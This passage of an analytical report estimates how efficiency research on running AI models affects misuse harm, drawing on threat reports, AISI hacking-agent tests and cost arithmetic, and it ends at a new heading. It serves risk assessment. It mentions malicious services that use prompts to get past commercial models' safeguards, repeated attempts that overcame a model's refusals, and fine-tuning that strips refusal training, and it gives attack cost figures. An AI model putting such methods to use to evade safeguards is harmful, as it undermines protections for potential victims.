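The baseline is what an open model can already do, which a lag in months only summarizes. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about new models, quotes a test by Anthropic on 100 tasks that involve exploiting flaws in compiled programs. GLM-5.3 took full control of the program's execution in 4% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6%. GLM-5.2 never succeeded. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. A method that cut the cost of computing by a fifth would save such an attacker about $200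 per release, but the attack is possible without it.

### The strongest models and the hardware they need

The strongest open-weight model for general work is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported its release for download in early November. Willison notes that it scored 55 on a widely used benchmark index, compared with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for GPT-6 Astra.

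Kimi K3.1 Pro did less well on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' sessions turn out. It came first among open-weight models but only 13th overall, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). That difference fits Epoch AI's warning about public benchmarks. The model may also be less useful to hackers than its general scores suggest. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company reduced the hacking data before releasing the weights.

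Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 5.6 TB at 16 bits each and 1.4 TB at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit version would need 18 graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. The table gives approximate memory needs for its predecessor, Kimi K3, and three smaller models. The figures come from Willison; from *Kimi K3* and *GLM-5.3-Flash*, two guides by Unsloth, which publishes free compression software; and from *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth*, a guide by Thunder Compute, which rents out processors. The 4-bit figure for GLM-5.2 is a minimum calculated from its number of parameters.

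| Model | Parameters | Least compressed | 4-bit version | Smallest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.6 TB | 1.5 TB | 610 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 1.5 TB | 377 GB | 223 GB |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 650 GB | 162 to 210 GB | 100 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 56 GB | 17 GB | Not listed |

Kimi K3 shrinks little at 4 bits because its developer already stores most of the weights that way.

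An actor without a rack of processors can keep most of a large model in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but much slower. SlavikF's *Performance report UD-Q3_K_XL on RTX 5090 + 384GB DDR5* describes a 3-bit version of GLM-5.2 that wrote about four tokens a second on one gaming graphics card and 384 GB of ordinary memory. A reasoning model may write 20,000 tokens before it finishes an answer, which would take 83 minutes at that speed.

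Models that fit entirely on a gaming card run much faster. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best of these were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Its researchers compared score trends for small open models with those for the best models of any kind. The average lag was between 6.3 and 7.4 months on three of their measures and 12.4 months on the fourth, which is based on the answers people prefer. The researchers warn that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

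That estimate is over a year old, and small models have kept improving since. In August 2026, Willison reported that Qwen 3.8 27B had come within one point, on the same benchmark index, of GLM-5.2 and the latest DeepSeek V4 Pro, which have 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. Willison called it astonishing but found that it "wildly" overthinks by default, so the extra tokens offset some of what its users save on memory.

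### What the free tools do, and what they cost in quality

Free quantization software compresses a model into a smaller file, and a free inference program loads that file and produces text. Most users need only the inference program, because volunteers and companies such as Unsloth publish compressed files, often within days of a model's release.

Running these models takes little skill. Unsloth offers a desktop application for Windows, Mac and Linux that lets users search for and download models. It chooses the settings and moves part of the model to ordinary memory if the graphics card doesn't have enough. For people with servers, the download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* shows how to install vLLM and start the model with two short commands. Very new models can be harder to run. At first, llama.cpp users had to build a modified version of the program to run GLM-5.3-Flash, which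 would deter some people.

Compressing a model to 8 bits reduces its accuracy only slightly. In *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?*, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 tests on Llama 3.1 models. Models in one 8-bit format lost essentially no accuracy, those in another lost 1% to 3%, and those with 4-bit weights did better than the researchers had expected.

Losses grow quickly below 4 bits. Unsloth measured how often compressed versions of GLM-5.3-Flash have the same most likely next token as the original, and the table shows its results. The third column gives the file size divided by the number of parameters, which is higher than the format names suggest. A "1-bit" file averages 2.3 bits per parameter because some layers stay at higher precision.

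| Name of format | File size | Average bits per parameter | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-bit | 292 GB | 7.3 | 95% |
| 4-bit | 200 GB | 5.0 | 92% |
| 3-bit | 148 GB | 3.7 | 86% |
| 2-bit | 109 GB | 2.7 | 78% |
| 1-bit | 93 GB | 2.3 | 71% |

It is hard to tell from these figures how much ability a model loses. Many of the differences are harmless, such as synonyms, but one wrong token can break a long piece of code. Unsloth describes its 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 as "generally lossless", which is optimistic if that version also differs from the original on one token in thirteen.

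The choice of file matters as much as the number of bits. Unsloth compared its own smallest version of Kimi K3, at 594 GB, with another publisher's version at 619 GB. The original model had a perplexity of 1.46, Unsloth's version 2.58, and the other publisher's 54.56, which would make that last version nearly useless. Unsloth has an interest in the result, but the choice of test alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. A criminal who downloads a bad file may wrongly conclude that the model can't do the job.

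### What malicious actors use in practice

The best-documented cases of malicious use involve commercial models that run on the provider's computers. In late 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work, as *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* recounts. A more efficient way to run open-weight models would not have made that campaign cheaper.

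Other actors steal access to AI services. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, Microsoft (2025) described a group it calls Storm-2139, which got in using customers' exposed login details. The group altered what the services would produce and resold access to people who wanted to make harmful images, including fake sexual images of celebrities.

A larger grey market also sells cheap access. Willison summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard into resellers, mostly in China, who pool accounts from many sources and sell tokens below the official price. Some abuse free trials or route requests through companies' unprotected customer-service bots, and some pay with stolen cards. Many of their customers just want a discount or live where the service is unavailable. But for a fraudster, a stolen account is a strong substitute for efficiency research, because it provides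 a better model than most people could run at home, at someone else's expense.

Malicious actors use open-weight models, though not always on their own machines. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) described malware that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine. The malware prompted an open-weight Qwen model to write commands for collecting files from the victim's computer. It reached the model through the website Hugging Face, so the hackers didn't need a graphics processor.

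Hosted open-weight models can be very cheap. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the other two. Safeguards did little to obstruct the tests. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but a few repeated attempts got past these refusals.

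There is less evidence of malicious actors running models locally. OpenAI's February 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a social media monitoring tool, apparently from China, that seemed to run on one of Meta's Llama models. OpenAI learned of it only because someone had used ChatGPT to debug the tool's code. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) examines 212 malicious services built on language models. Some sent their customers' requests to commercial models with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, while others used open models that refuse very few requests. Criminals who buy such a service may not know which kind of model they are using.

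### What silence about efficiency research can show

None of these accounts describes criminals adopting a recent method for pruning a cache or compressing a model. This is weak evidence that criminals don't use such methods, because the companies that publish threat reports mostly see their own customers. Anthropic can examine the records of a Claude account, but nobody keeps such records for a model on a criminal's own computer. The reports therefore make commercial models look like a larger share of criminal use than they are.

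If reports don't mention criminals using a method, the strength of that evidence against its use depends on how likely the reports would be to mention it if it were happening. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% belief that some criminals use a particular method. If the reports would mention such use 80% of the time, finding no mention lowers the belief to about 17%. If they would mention it only 10% of the time, the belief falls to just about 47%.

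The lower figure is more realistic for efficiency methods, because people can adopt these methods without noticing. In September 2026, Unsloth announced changes that made GLM-5.3-Flash up to 3.3 times as fast on long texts. Users of its desktop application only had to install the latest version to get them. A criminal who did so would have adopted new efficiency research without reading about it, and investigators would have had no reason to record the version number. Similarly, anyone who downloads a 4-bit model file is using the results of several years of quantization research.

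Silence on criminal forums is more informative about methods that are hard to use. If a method required special training or custom code, criminals would probably ask each other for help or sell a finished version, and researchers who read the forums might notice. Silence is therefore evidence that *a* (the share of actors who adopt a method) is low while the method exists only as research code, but not once a popular program includes it.

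The availability of strong open models also does not show how much harm people do with them. Polls in June and September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Such polls could miss attacks on companies or a small increase, but they are a reason not to infer *h*, the yearly harm in the baseline, from benchmark scores.

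### When existing tools are not a substitute

The argument that malicious actors already have what they need is strongest for undemanding work. A fraudster who writes short messages can run a 4-bit Qwen model on one gaming card, so a method that saves another gigabyte of memory makes almost no difference. The argument is much weaker when existing tools don't solve the actor's problem, because whether a free tool meets the same need as the new method matters more than how many free tools there are.

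Current tools don't always meet an actor's need for model quality. Someone with a 128 GB computer can already run GLM-5.3-Flash, but only in a version of about 3 bits or fewer. The 120 GB version that Unsloth recommends for such computers agrees with the original on 82% of tokens. A new method that matched the quality of the 200 GB version in 120 GB would give that person something no current tool offers. An actor with 256 GB would gain little, because they can already run the 200 GB version.

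Existing tools can also leave some of a model's memory use unchanged. Quantizing the weights, for example, doesn't shrink the KV cache, which might limit the choice of model. In Epoch AI's calculation for a 32 GB gaming card, 29.8 GiB of memory is usable. The cache for a text of about 8,000 tokens takes 6.6 GiB and the software takes 2 GiB, which leaves room for a model with about 42 billion parameters at 4 bits. If pruning cut the cache to a third of its size, the limit would rise to about 51 billion.

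The extra room helps only if someone has released a better model between those two sizes. If the best small model has 27 billion parameters and the next worthwhile one has 120 billion, the actor runs the same model as before, but can use it on longer texts. The benefit could therefore go from nothing to substantial when a developer releases a 48-billion-parameter model, even if the method doesn't change.

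The need for secrecy can also rule out the cheapest alternatives. A stolen account costs almost nothing to use, but the provider can read the requests and close the account. A spy who wants to analyse stolen documents may not accept that risk, and renting a server also leaves records. The baseline for that spy is the best model that fits on hardware they control, however cheap hosted models become.

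## Testing whether computing power limits the misuse

An actor who has a free model and free tools to compress it may still lack the processors to run the model as often as they want, or to run a better one. In that case even a modest efficiency gain could add to the harm. But many malicious actors run short of something else first, and what that is depends on the kind of misuse.

### The case for concern

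The concern rests on the access effect that Pilz, Heim and Brown described in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. As computing becomes more efficient, small groups can afford capabilities that only large developers had before. Meanwhile, the performance effect keeps the large developers ahead.

Large developers can use their lead to protect everyone else. They can use their better models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, and they have enough processors to run many more copies than an attacker can. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz urge governments and developers to build such defences before poorer groups can reproduce a new capability.

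A lead is less useful when a task has a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model makes no practical difference. A scam email can only be so convincing, so small actors eventually catch up. Some capabilities also favour the attacker. Even a very good protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker model.

Pilz, Heim and Brown assume that actors can use only the models they train themselves. For malicious actors who download models instead, the access effect occurs at inference, when a saving lets them run a model they couldn't run before.

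Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, made a related argument. They imagined ranking potential attackers by net benefit, meaning what each would gain from an attack minus what they would spend and risk. Cheaper fine-tuning raises the net benefit, so some people who were just below zero, and would not have attacked, move above it. It also helps governments monitor and stop attackers, which lowers the net benefit, but they argued that attackers would gain more overall. Their example was a small group planning a chemical attack, though they noted that the models of 2023 did not seem helpful for that.

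This argument shows the direction of the effect but not its size. If an attack costs $50,000 and fine-tuning accounts for $200 of that, halving the price of fine-tuning lowers the total by 0.2%. Very few people will be so evenly balanced between attacking and not attacking that this saving changes their decision.

### A test for the binding constraint

The size of the effect depends on whether malicious actors would do more harm if computing cost half as much, which analysts can consider one actor at a time.

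Suppose a gang can afford to generate and send two million scam messages a month. Spam filters stop 99% of them, and one in 200 of the remaining 20,000 recipients replies, so the gang gets 100 replies, but its staff can handle only 40. With cheaper computing, the gang could send four million messages and get 200 replies. This might let it choose slightly better victims, but staff time would still limit it to handling 40 replies.

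What limits a gang can change, so an assessment made before it automated its conversations may be wrong afterwards. If the gang uses a model to handle the conversations, it can pursue all 100 victims, but it may then run out of bank accounts to receive the money. Each step that criminals automate replaces labour with computation, which makes computing power more likely to become the limit.

Often no resource runs out completely, and each extra attack simply costs more money. The effect then depends on how much of that money goes on computing:

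**rise in harm ≈ responsiveness to total cost × computing's share of the cost × saving on computing**

Suppose computing makes up 4% of the cost of an extra attack. Halving the price of computing then lowers the cost of that attack by 2%. If attackers launch 1.5% more attacks for every 1% fall in cost, harm rises by 3%. This corresponds to a responsiveness *e* of only about 0.04 in the formula for added harm.

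If a capability is all-or-nothing, halving its cost changes the outcome only for actors whose budgets lie between half the original cost and the full cost. All other actors either could already afford it or still can't.

Analysts can rarely inspect a criminal's accounts, so most of the evidence comes from simulations and tests of what attacks would cost. The values suggested below for *b*, the share of misuse that computing power limits, are rough judgements based on that evidence.

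### Fraud and disinformation

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates how much computing power an actor would need to repeat well-known campaigns with small open-weight models. Puri, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, based the estimates on historical cases because it is hard to say in the abstract how much harm a thousand or a million posts would do.

| Campaign | Historical case | Simulated work |
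|---|---|---|
| Email fraud | Ubiquiti Networks lost over $46 million in 2015 | 2,500 to 25,000 emails in 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | 13,000 automated accounts posted about 65,000 tweets about the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
| Fake nude images | The DeepNude program, released in 2019 | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |
| Voice-cloning fraud | Phone scams reported in 2023 | One spoken reply within 1 to 2 seconds |

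The simulation worked as follows:

1. Puri broke each campaign into tasks, such as writing a post, making an image or turning text into speech.
2. Puri ran small models on a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip, and measured the computation and memory traffic that each task needed.
3. For each campaign, Puri added up the tasks and divided by the time available.
4. Puri repeated the calculation many times with different numbers of posts, lengths of text and sizes of model, from 2 to 30 billion parameters, and kept the middle 95% of the results.
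5. Puri then made the top of each range ten times higher, to allow for work the simulation left out (such as researching victims), and the bottom ten times lower, to allow for more efficient software.

A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, had enough capacity for a large part of every campaign's range. The capacity of ten V100s exceeded the top of every range. Puri writes that such a system would cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay.

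A rough calculation shows why the disinformation campaign needs so little computing power. It consists of at most 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each, or 10 million tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up 60 GB at 16 bits, and a program that writes one post at a time has to read all 60 GB for every token. To write all the posts in 15 days, it would have to read about 460 GB a second, roughly half of what a V100 can read. The model would have to be compressed or split between chips to fit into memory. A program that writes many posts at once needs to read much less, because it uses each reading of the weights for all of them.

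The results depend on the assumption that models under 30 billion parameters are good enough, which Puri says is not fully proven. As partial support, Puri cites a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. The assumption has also become more likely to hold as small models have improved.

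Historical cases may understate how much malicious actors would attempt today. The size of the Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit campaign reflects what people could manage without modern language models, and someone with today's models might want to do a thousand times as much. Puri replies that scale doesn't always translate into impact, and points out that some researchers think the Brexit campaign influenced the vote despite its modest size. A propagandist who posts a thousand times as much also needs accounts that the platforms don't close and readers with time to pay attention.

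Live phone fraud is the most likely exception. Puri simulated one conversation, in which the software transcribes the victim's words, writes a reply and speaks it within two seconds. A gang that wants to hold 500 conversations at once needs far more computing power, even if each processor can handle several calls. The gang also can't spread the work over a month, as a propagandist can, because victims hang up if the reply is late.

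There is fairly strong evidence that computing power does not limit fraud and disinformation in text and images, and *b* is probably below 0.05 for these uses. For automated phone calls, *b* might be 0.2 or more, but there is much less evidence.

### Information for weapons

Someone who wants a model's help making a weapon needs correct answers, but not many of them. At $10 per million tokens, a long conversation of 100,000 tokens costs $1, so halving the price would save 50 cents.

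Other obstacles matter more than computing power. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, though the reason a user gives can affect whether a model complies. Chan and colleagues described this training as fragile and easy to remove from a downloadable model. A malicious user also has to recognise mistakes in the answers and act on the correct ones. As Puri notes, a model might produce the structure of a virus, but making the virus still takes a laboratory.

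Puri also warns that someone who uses AI to design a deadly pathogen might need very little computing power to cause a catastrophe. This is a reason to worry about the models, but it makes efficiency research less important, because reducing the computing power a task needs adds little when it already needs little. Even training takes little computing power for some specialised scientific models. By Pilz, Heim and Brown's figures, training the protein predictor AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

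Computing power could still limit someone who runs models only on their own computer to avoid detection. If the largest model that fits makes serious mistakes and a larger one doesn't, a method that saves memory could let that person run the larger model and get better advice. But it would be unusual for someone to be able to pay for materials and a laboratory but not for a bigger computer.

Costs and reasoning therefore make a strong case that computing power isn't what limits misuse, but nobody seems to have tested whether cheaper inference would let anyone get further with a weapon. A value of 0.01 for *b* seems reasonable. It should not be rounded down to zero, because a successful attack could do enormous harm.

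### Cyberattacks by AI agents

An AI agent that attacks a network works for hours, trying commands and reading the results, so it uses far more computation than a chatbot. More computation also makes it more likely to succeed. For AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave agents unusually large computing budgets on hacking tasks. In AISI's tests, each doubling of tokens raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Agents failed about 8% of the tasks with a budget of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. Even with the larger budget, an attempt cost about $10 on average.

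Long attacks need the largest budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs rise almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's 20-hour simulated network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates that with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeed as often on 14-hour tasks. At that rate, doubling the budget makes the longest task they can manage about 1.6 times as long.

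These results allow a rough estimate of *e*, the responsiveness of harm to cheaper computing. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is an increase of about 5.4 points for each doubling. If the price of a token halves, an attacker who spends the same amount as before on 50-million-token attempts has several options:

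| Use of the saving | Effect on successful attacks | *e* |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many tokens per attempt | Success rate rises from 30% to about 35% | 0.24 |
| Two attempts on each target | Success rate rises to 51% at most, if the attempts are independent | 0.77 |
| Twice as many targets | Successes double | 1 |
| No further attacks | None | 0 |

The figure for two attempts is probably too high, because an agent that fails against a target once will often fail again for the same reason. A ransomware gang that will attack anyone can use the extra targets, as long as it has people to negotiate the ransoms and a way to launder them, but an attacker who wants one particular company's secrets can't. The same saving could therefore be worth four times as much to the gang as to a spy who uses it for longer attempts.

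#### What a hardened network costs to attack

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a much harder test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Agents started without login details and had to gain control of the research department's Windows systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

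*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, compared with a median cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

A company's secrets can be worth millions of dollars, so an attacker who would pay $84 to get them would almost certainly pay $168. Halving the price matters more to someone who attacks in bulk. At $168 each, attempts on 10,000 such networks would cost about $1.7 million, which a gang might not have before any money comes in.

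The test conditions make it hard to apply these prices to real attacks. Several of them helped the models:

- AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off one important Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

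Other conditions could make the results too low, since bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might improve them. The network was also small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

Active defenders would affect more than the price of an attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* notes that models in the institute's earlier simulations faced no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. On a defended network, each failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice and block the attacker. Attacks may then be limited by how many attempts an attacker can make before being caught, and cheaper tokens would not increase that number.

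#### Ability and computing power

The difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors suggests that an agent's ability often matters more than its budget. AISI's April test of The Last Ones also suggests this. With budgets of up to 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate for that model on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones.

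Tools can also make up for a weaker model. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in which Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18 models. Once the testers paired it with inexpensive attack software, its low rank no longer reflected the threat it posed. An attacker may therefore gain more from the right software than from cheaper tokens.

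More computation during inference can partly make up for a less capable model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the computation needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same performance. By that estimate, halving the cost of inference helps about as much as using a model trained with 1.6 times the computation. MIRI found that this substitution is limited, because performance stops improving after a certain number of tokens and larger models gain more from each token on long, difficult tasks. The abstract of AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports no such plateau in simulated attacks, so extra computation may help more in hacking than elsewhere.

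#### Attackers who use their own hardware

An interpretability finding would lower the $168 bill only if OpenAI used it and reduced its prices. It could do more for attackers who run open-weight models themselves, some of whom are short of computing power. If an attack took as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run, and the model wrote only a tenth of them and read the rest, the home computer that ran GLM-5.2 at four tokens a second would need three weeks for the writing alone. Agents also build up long histories of commands and results, so methods that shrink the KV cache could help these attackers.

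But no one has shown that open-weight models can defeat a network like Zero Energy, and most attackers could rent a faster machine or steal access to one. The attackers who most clearly need efficiency gains are those who want to hit many targets cheaply and those who can't risk using anyone else's computer.

The evidence that more computing power leads to more success is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, but the evidence that attackers are short of computing power is mixed. A *b* of 0.1 to 0.4 seems reasonable for attackers as a whole. It should be near zero for a well-funded spy with a single target, and much higher for a gang that has automated most of its work.

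### Training and fine-tuning harmful models

Fine-tuning usually takes little computation. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of text takes 4.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the formula 6 × *P* × *D*. That is one hundred-thousandth of the computation needed to train the same model on a trillion tokens. A processor that performs 200 trillion useful operations a second would finish in 40 minutes.

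Memory used to be the greater obstacle. Ordinary fine-tuning of this model takes 128 GB, at 16 bytes per parameter. By 2023, Chan and colleagues could already cite methods that need much less. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, which reduced the number of parameters to train in GPT-3 by a factor of about 10,000. Combining LoRA with quantization reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15. That would bring 128 GB down to about 9 GB, which fits on a gaming graphics card. To make a difference here, a new method would have to improve on those savings.

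Suitable training data is often harder to get than computing power. Chan and colleagues' argument applies only where an attacker has data that would teach the model something useful for the attack. An attacker could ask another model to write the data, but researchers disagreed in 2023 about how well that worked. Generating and checking large amounts of data takes inference, so cheaper inference might help the attacker a little.

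Chan and colleagues also worried that many people might each contribute a processor to train a model that none of them could afford alone. In one experiment they cite, training over a network 100 times slower than a data centre's took only 1.7 to 3.5 times as long. The contributors would still need to trust each other enough to collaborate, and have a reason not to download an existing model.

Computing power limits who can train a capable model from scratch. But if a training run costs $50 million, a method that halves the cost helps only actors with between $25 million and $50 million to spend. Few criminals have budgets in that range, and a state that does could start from an open-weight model.

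The evidence suggests that *b* is around 0.05 for fine-tuning, mostly because some actors want to adapt models too large for their hardware. For training from scratch, *b* is close to 1, but so few malicious actors attempt it that the added harm is probably small.

### Mass surveillance and other continuous uses

Puri accepts that scale directly makes some threats more severe, such as mass surveillance and drone swarms. A government that monitors its citizens has to process new messages every day, and it needs more computing power for each additional person it watches.

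Suppose a government uses a model with 8 billion parameters to read 5,000 tokens a day from each of 10 million people. At two operations per parameter for each token, this takes 8 × 10²⁰ operations a day. About 46 processors could handle that if each performed 200 trillion useful operations a second, so basic monitoring of text is cheap for a state. If the government adds transcripts of phone calls, bringing the total to 50,000 tokens per person, and uses a model ten times as large to understand them better, it needs about 4,600 processors. Halving the computation per token would free about 2,300 of them, enough to monitor another 10 million people.

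A state has enough processors for an occasional task such as breaking into one network, but a mass surveillance system can use as many as the state will buy. Cheaper computing could therefore lead directly to more surveillance. The harm may grow more slowly than the number of people watched, because a government will usually start with those it most wants to control, and it needs police or officials to act on what the system finds. But people may censor themselves once they believe everyone is being watched, even if officials rarely act.

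A drone's processor has to be light and run on a battery, so a more efficient model might let the drone do something that no amount of money could otherwise buy. For drones, then, memory and energy use are more important to measure than the price of computing.

The case that computing power limits misuse is clearest for uses that run continuously, but the evidence is mainly arithmetic like this, since governments don't publish what their systems cost or whom they leave unwatched. A value of 0.5 for *b* is plausible for surveillance that relies on large models. Governments that run such surveillance also employ engineers who can turn a research paper into working software, so they are more likely than most criminals to adopt a new method before it is added to a popular program.

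## Working the estimate through with numbers

The formula for added harm can give a negligible or an alarming answer, because analysts have to assume most of its inputs. Consider two invented cases. In the low case, researchers publish code for a method that cuts an attacker's whole computing bill by about a quarter, and few attackers adopt it. In the high case, a popular program includes a method that halves the bill, and most of the attackers have automated their work so fully that computing power limits them.

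| Input | Low | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*, factor by which the method cuts cost | 1.3 | 2 | Assumed, though within the speedups NVIDIA measured for RocketKV |
| *e*, responsiveness of harm | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed, with loose support from AISI's tests of hacking agents |
| *a*, share of actors who adopt | 0.2 | 0.8 | Assumed |
| *b*, share limited by computing power | 0.1 | 0.8 | Assumed |
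| *p*, dependence on interpretability | 0.5 | 0.8 | Assumed, after comparing the histories of several methods |
| *L*, lead time in years | 0.5 | 1 | Assumed, since the measured gaps between rival papers are a poor guide |

The low case works out as follows:

1. √1.3 is 1.14, so harm rises by 14% wherever computing power is the limit and the attacker uses the method.
2. That applies to 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%, of the misuse, so total harm from this kind of misuse rises by 0.28%.
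3. There is a 50% chance that the method depended on interpretability, which brings the expected rise down to 0.14%.
4. The rise lasts half a year, so the finding adds about 0.07% of one year's harm.

In the high case, the method makes a difference in 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of the misuse, and it doubles the harm there. Multiplying by *p* gives 51%, and the one-year lead time leaves that unchanged.

If this kind of misuse does $1 billion of harm a year, the low case adds about $700,000 and the high case about $512 million. The baseline harm *h* is uncertain too. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts the total for all cybercrime at about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024, which *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats as a lower bound.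 It is usually better to report the percentage first and convert it to dollars separately, so readers can substitute their own *h*.

### Which inputs matter most

The high answer is about 730 times the low one. The difference in *b* accounts for a factor of 8, *g* and *e* together for about 7, *a* for 4, *L* for 2 and *p* for 1.6. The effects of *g* and *e* are hard to separate because each changes the other. If *g* is raised first, it triples the answer, and raising *e* then multiplies it by 2.4. If *e* is raised first, the factors are 2.1 for *e* and 3.3 for *g*.

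Measuring *b* exactly would shrink the gap from 730-fold to 91-fold, while measuring *p* exactly would shrink it only to 457-fold. This suggests that research on what limits attackers would improve the estimate more than further argument about who deserves credit for a method.

However, that conclusion depends on the ranges, and both cases describe a method that probably came from interpretability. Among real methods, *p* ranges from below 0.05 for LLM.int8() to about 0.7 for H3, a factor of at least 14. It therefore makes sense to check *p* early, because the analyst can often stop there if it is close to zero.

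### What published risk models suggest about the inputs

Researchers have built several quantitative models of AI misuse, though none of the models below isolates the effect of cheaper computing. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, cover nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Each of their models multiplies four quantities:

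**yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success**

They estimated each quantity for attackers with little or no AI, and again for attackers with AI of a given ability. Then they compared the logarithms of the changes to see which quantity contributed most to the increase in risk. No single quantity dominated, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The reasons given included a lack of infrastructure and the greater danger of being caught.

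Cheaper computing would probably act mainly through the number of attempts, so this is weak evidence that *e* is below 1. It is weak because a language model playing various cybersecurity experts supplied most of the estimates. Nine human experts who assessed one of the ransomware models expected much larger increases in risk, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. Murray and colleagues also left out possible responses by defenders, which would tend to lower *e*.

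*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* models a novice trying to make a dangerous pathogen. It makes the even stronger assumption that novices make a fixed number of requests to an AI assistant each day and gain little from making more. Under that assumption, *e* is about zero, so the price of computing hardly matters.

In other models, the main obstacle is something other than computing power. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* considers an attack that blacks out about 100 million people for a week, and concludes that the binding constraint appears to be the attackers' operational capacity. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) study self-spreading malware that destroys data. They identify the main bottleneck as a rare kind of exploit that takes over widely used software without any action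 by the victim. Computing power could still matter, since an attacker might use more of it to search for such an exploit, but only if the AI model is good enough to find one.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a LessWrong post, objects to this way of building models because the number of attacks may rise sharply once an attack becomes very profitable, and defenders will spend more once they lose too much money. The commenter thinks asking experts directly about the damage is more informative. In the formula for added harm, both effects have to go into *e*, so an analyst should try several values of *e* when the saving is large.

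### Turning the extremes into a range

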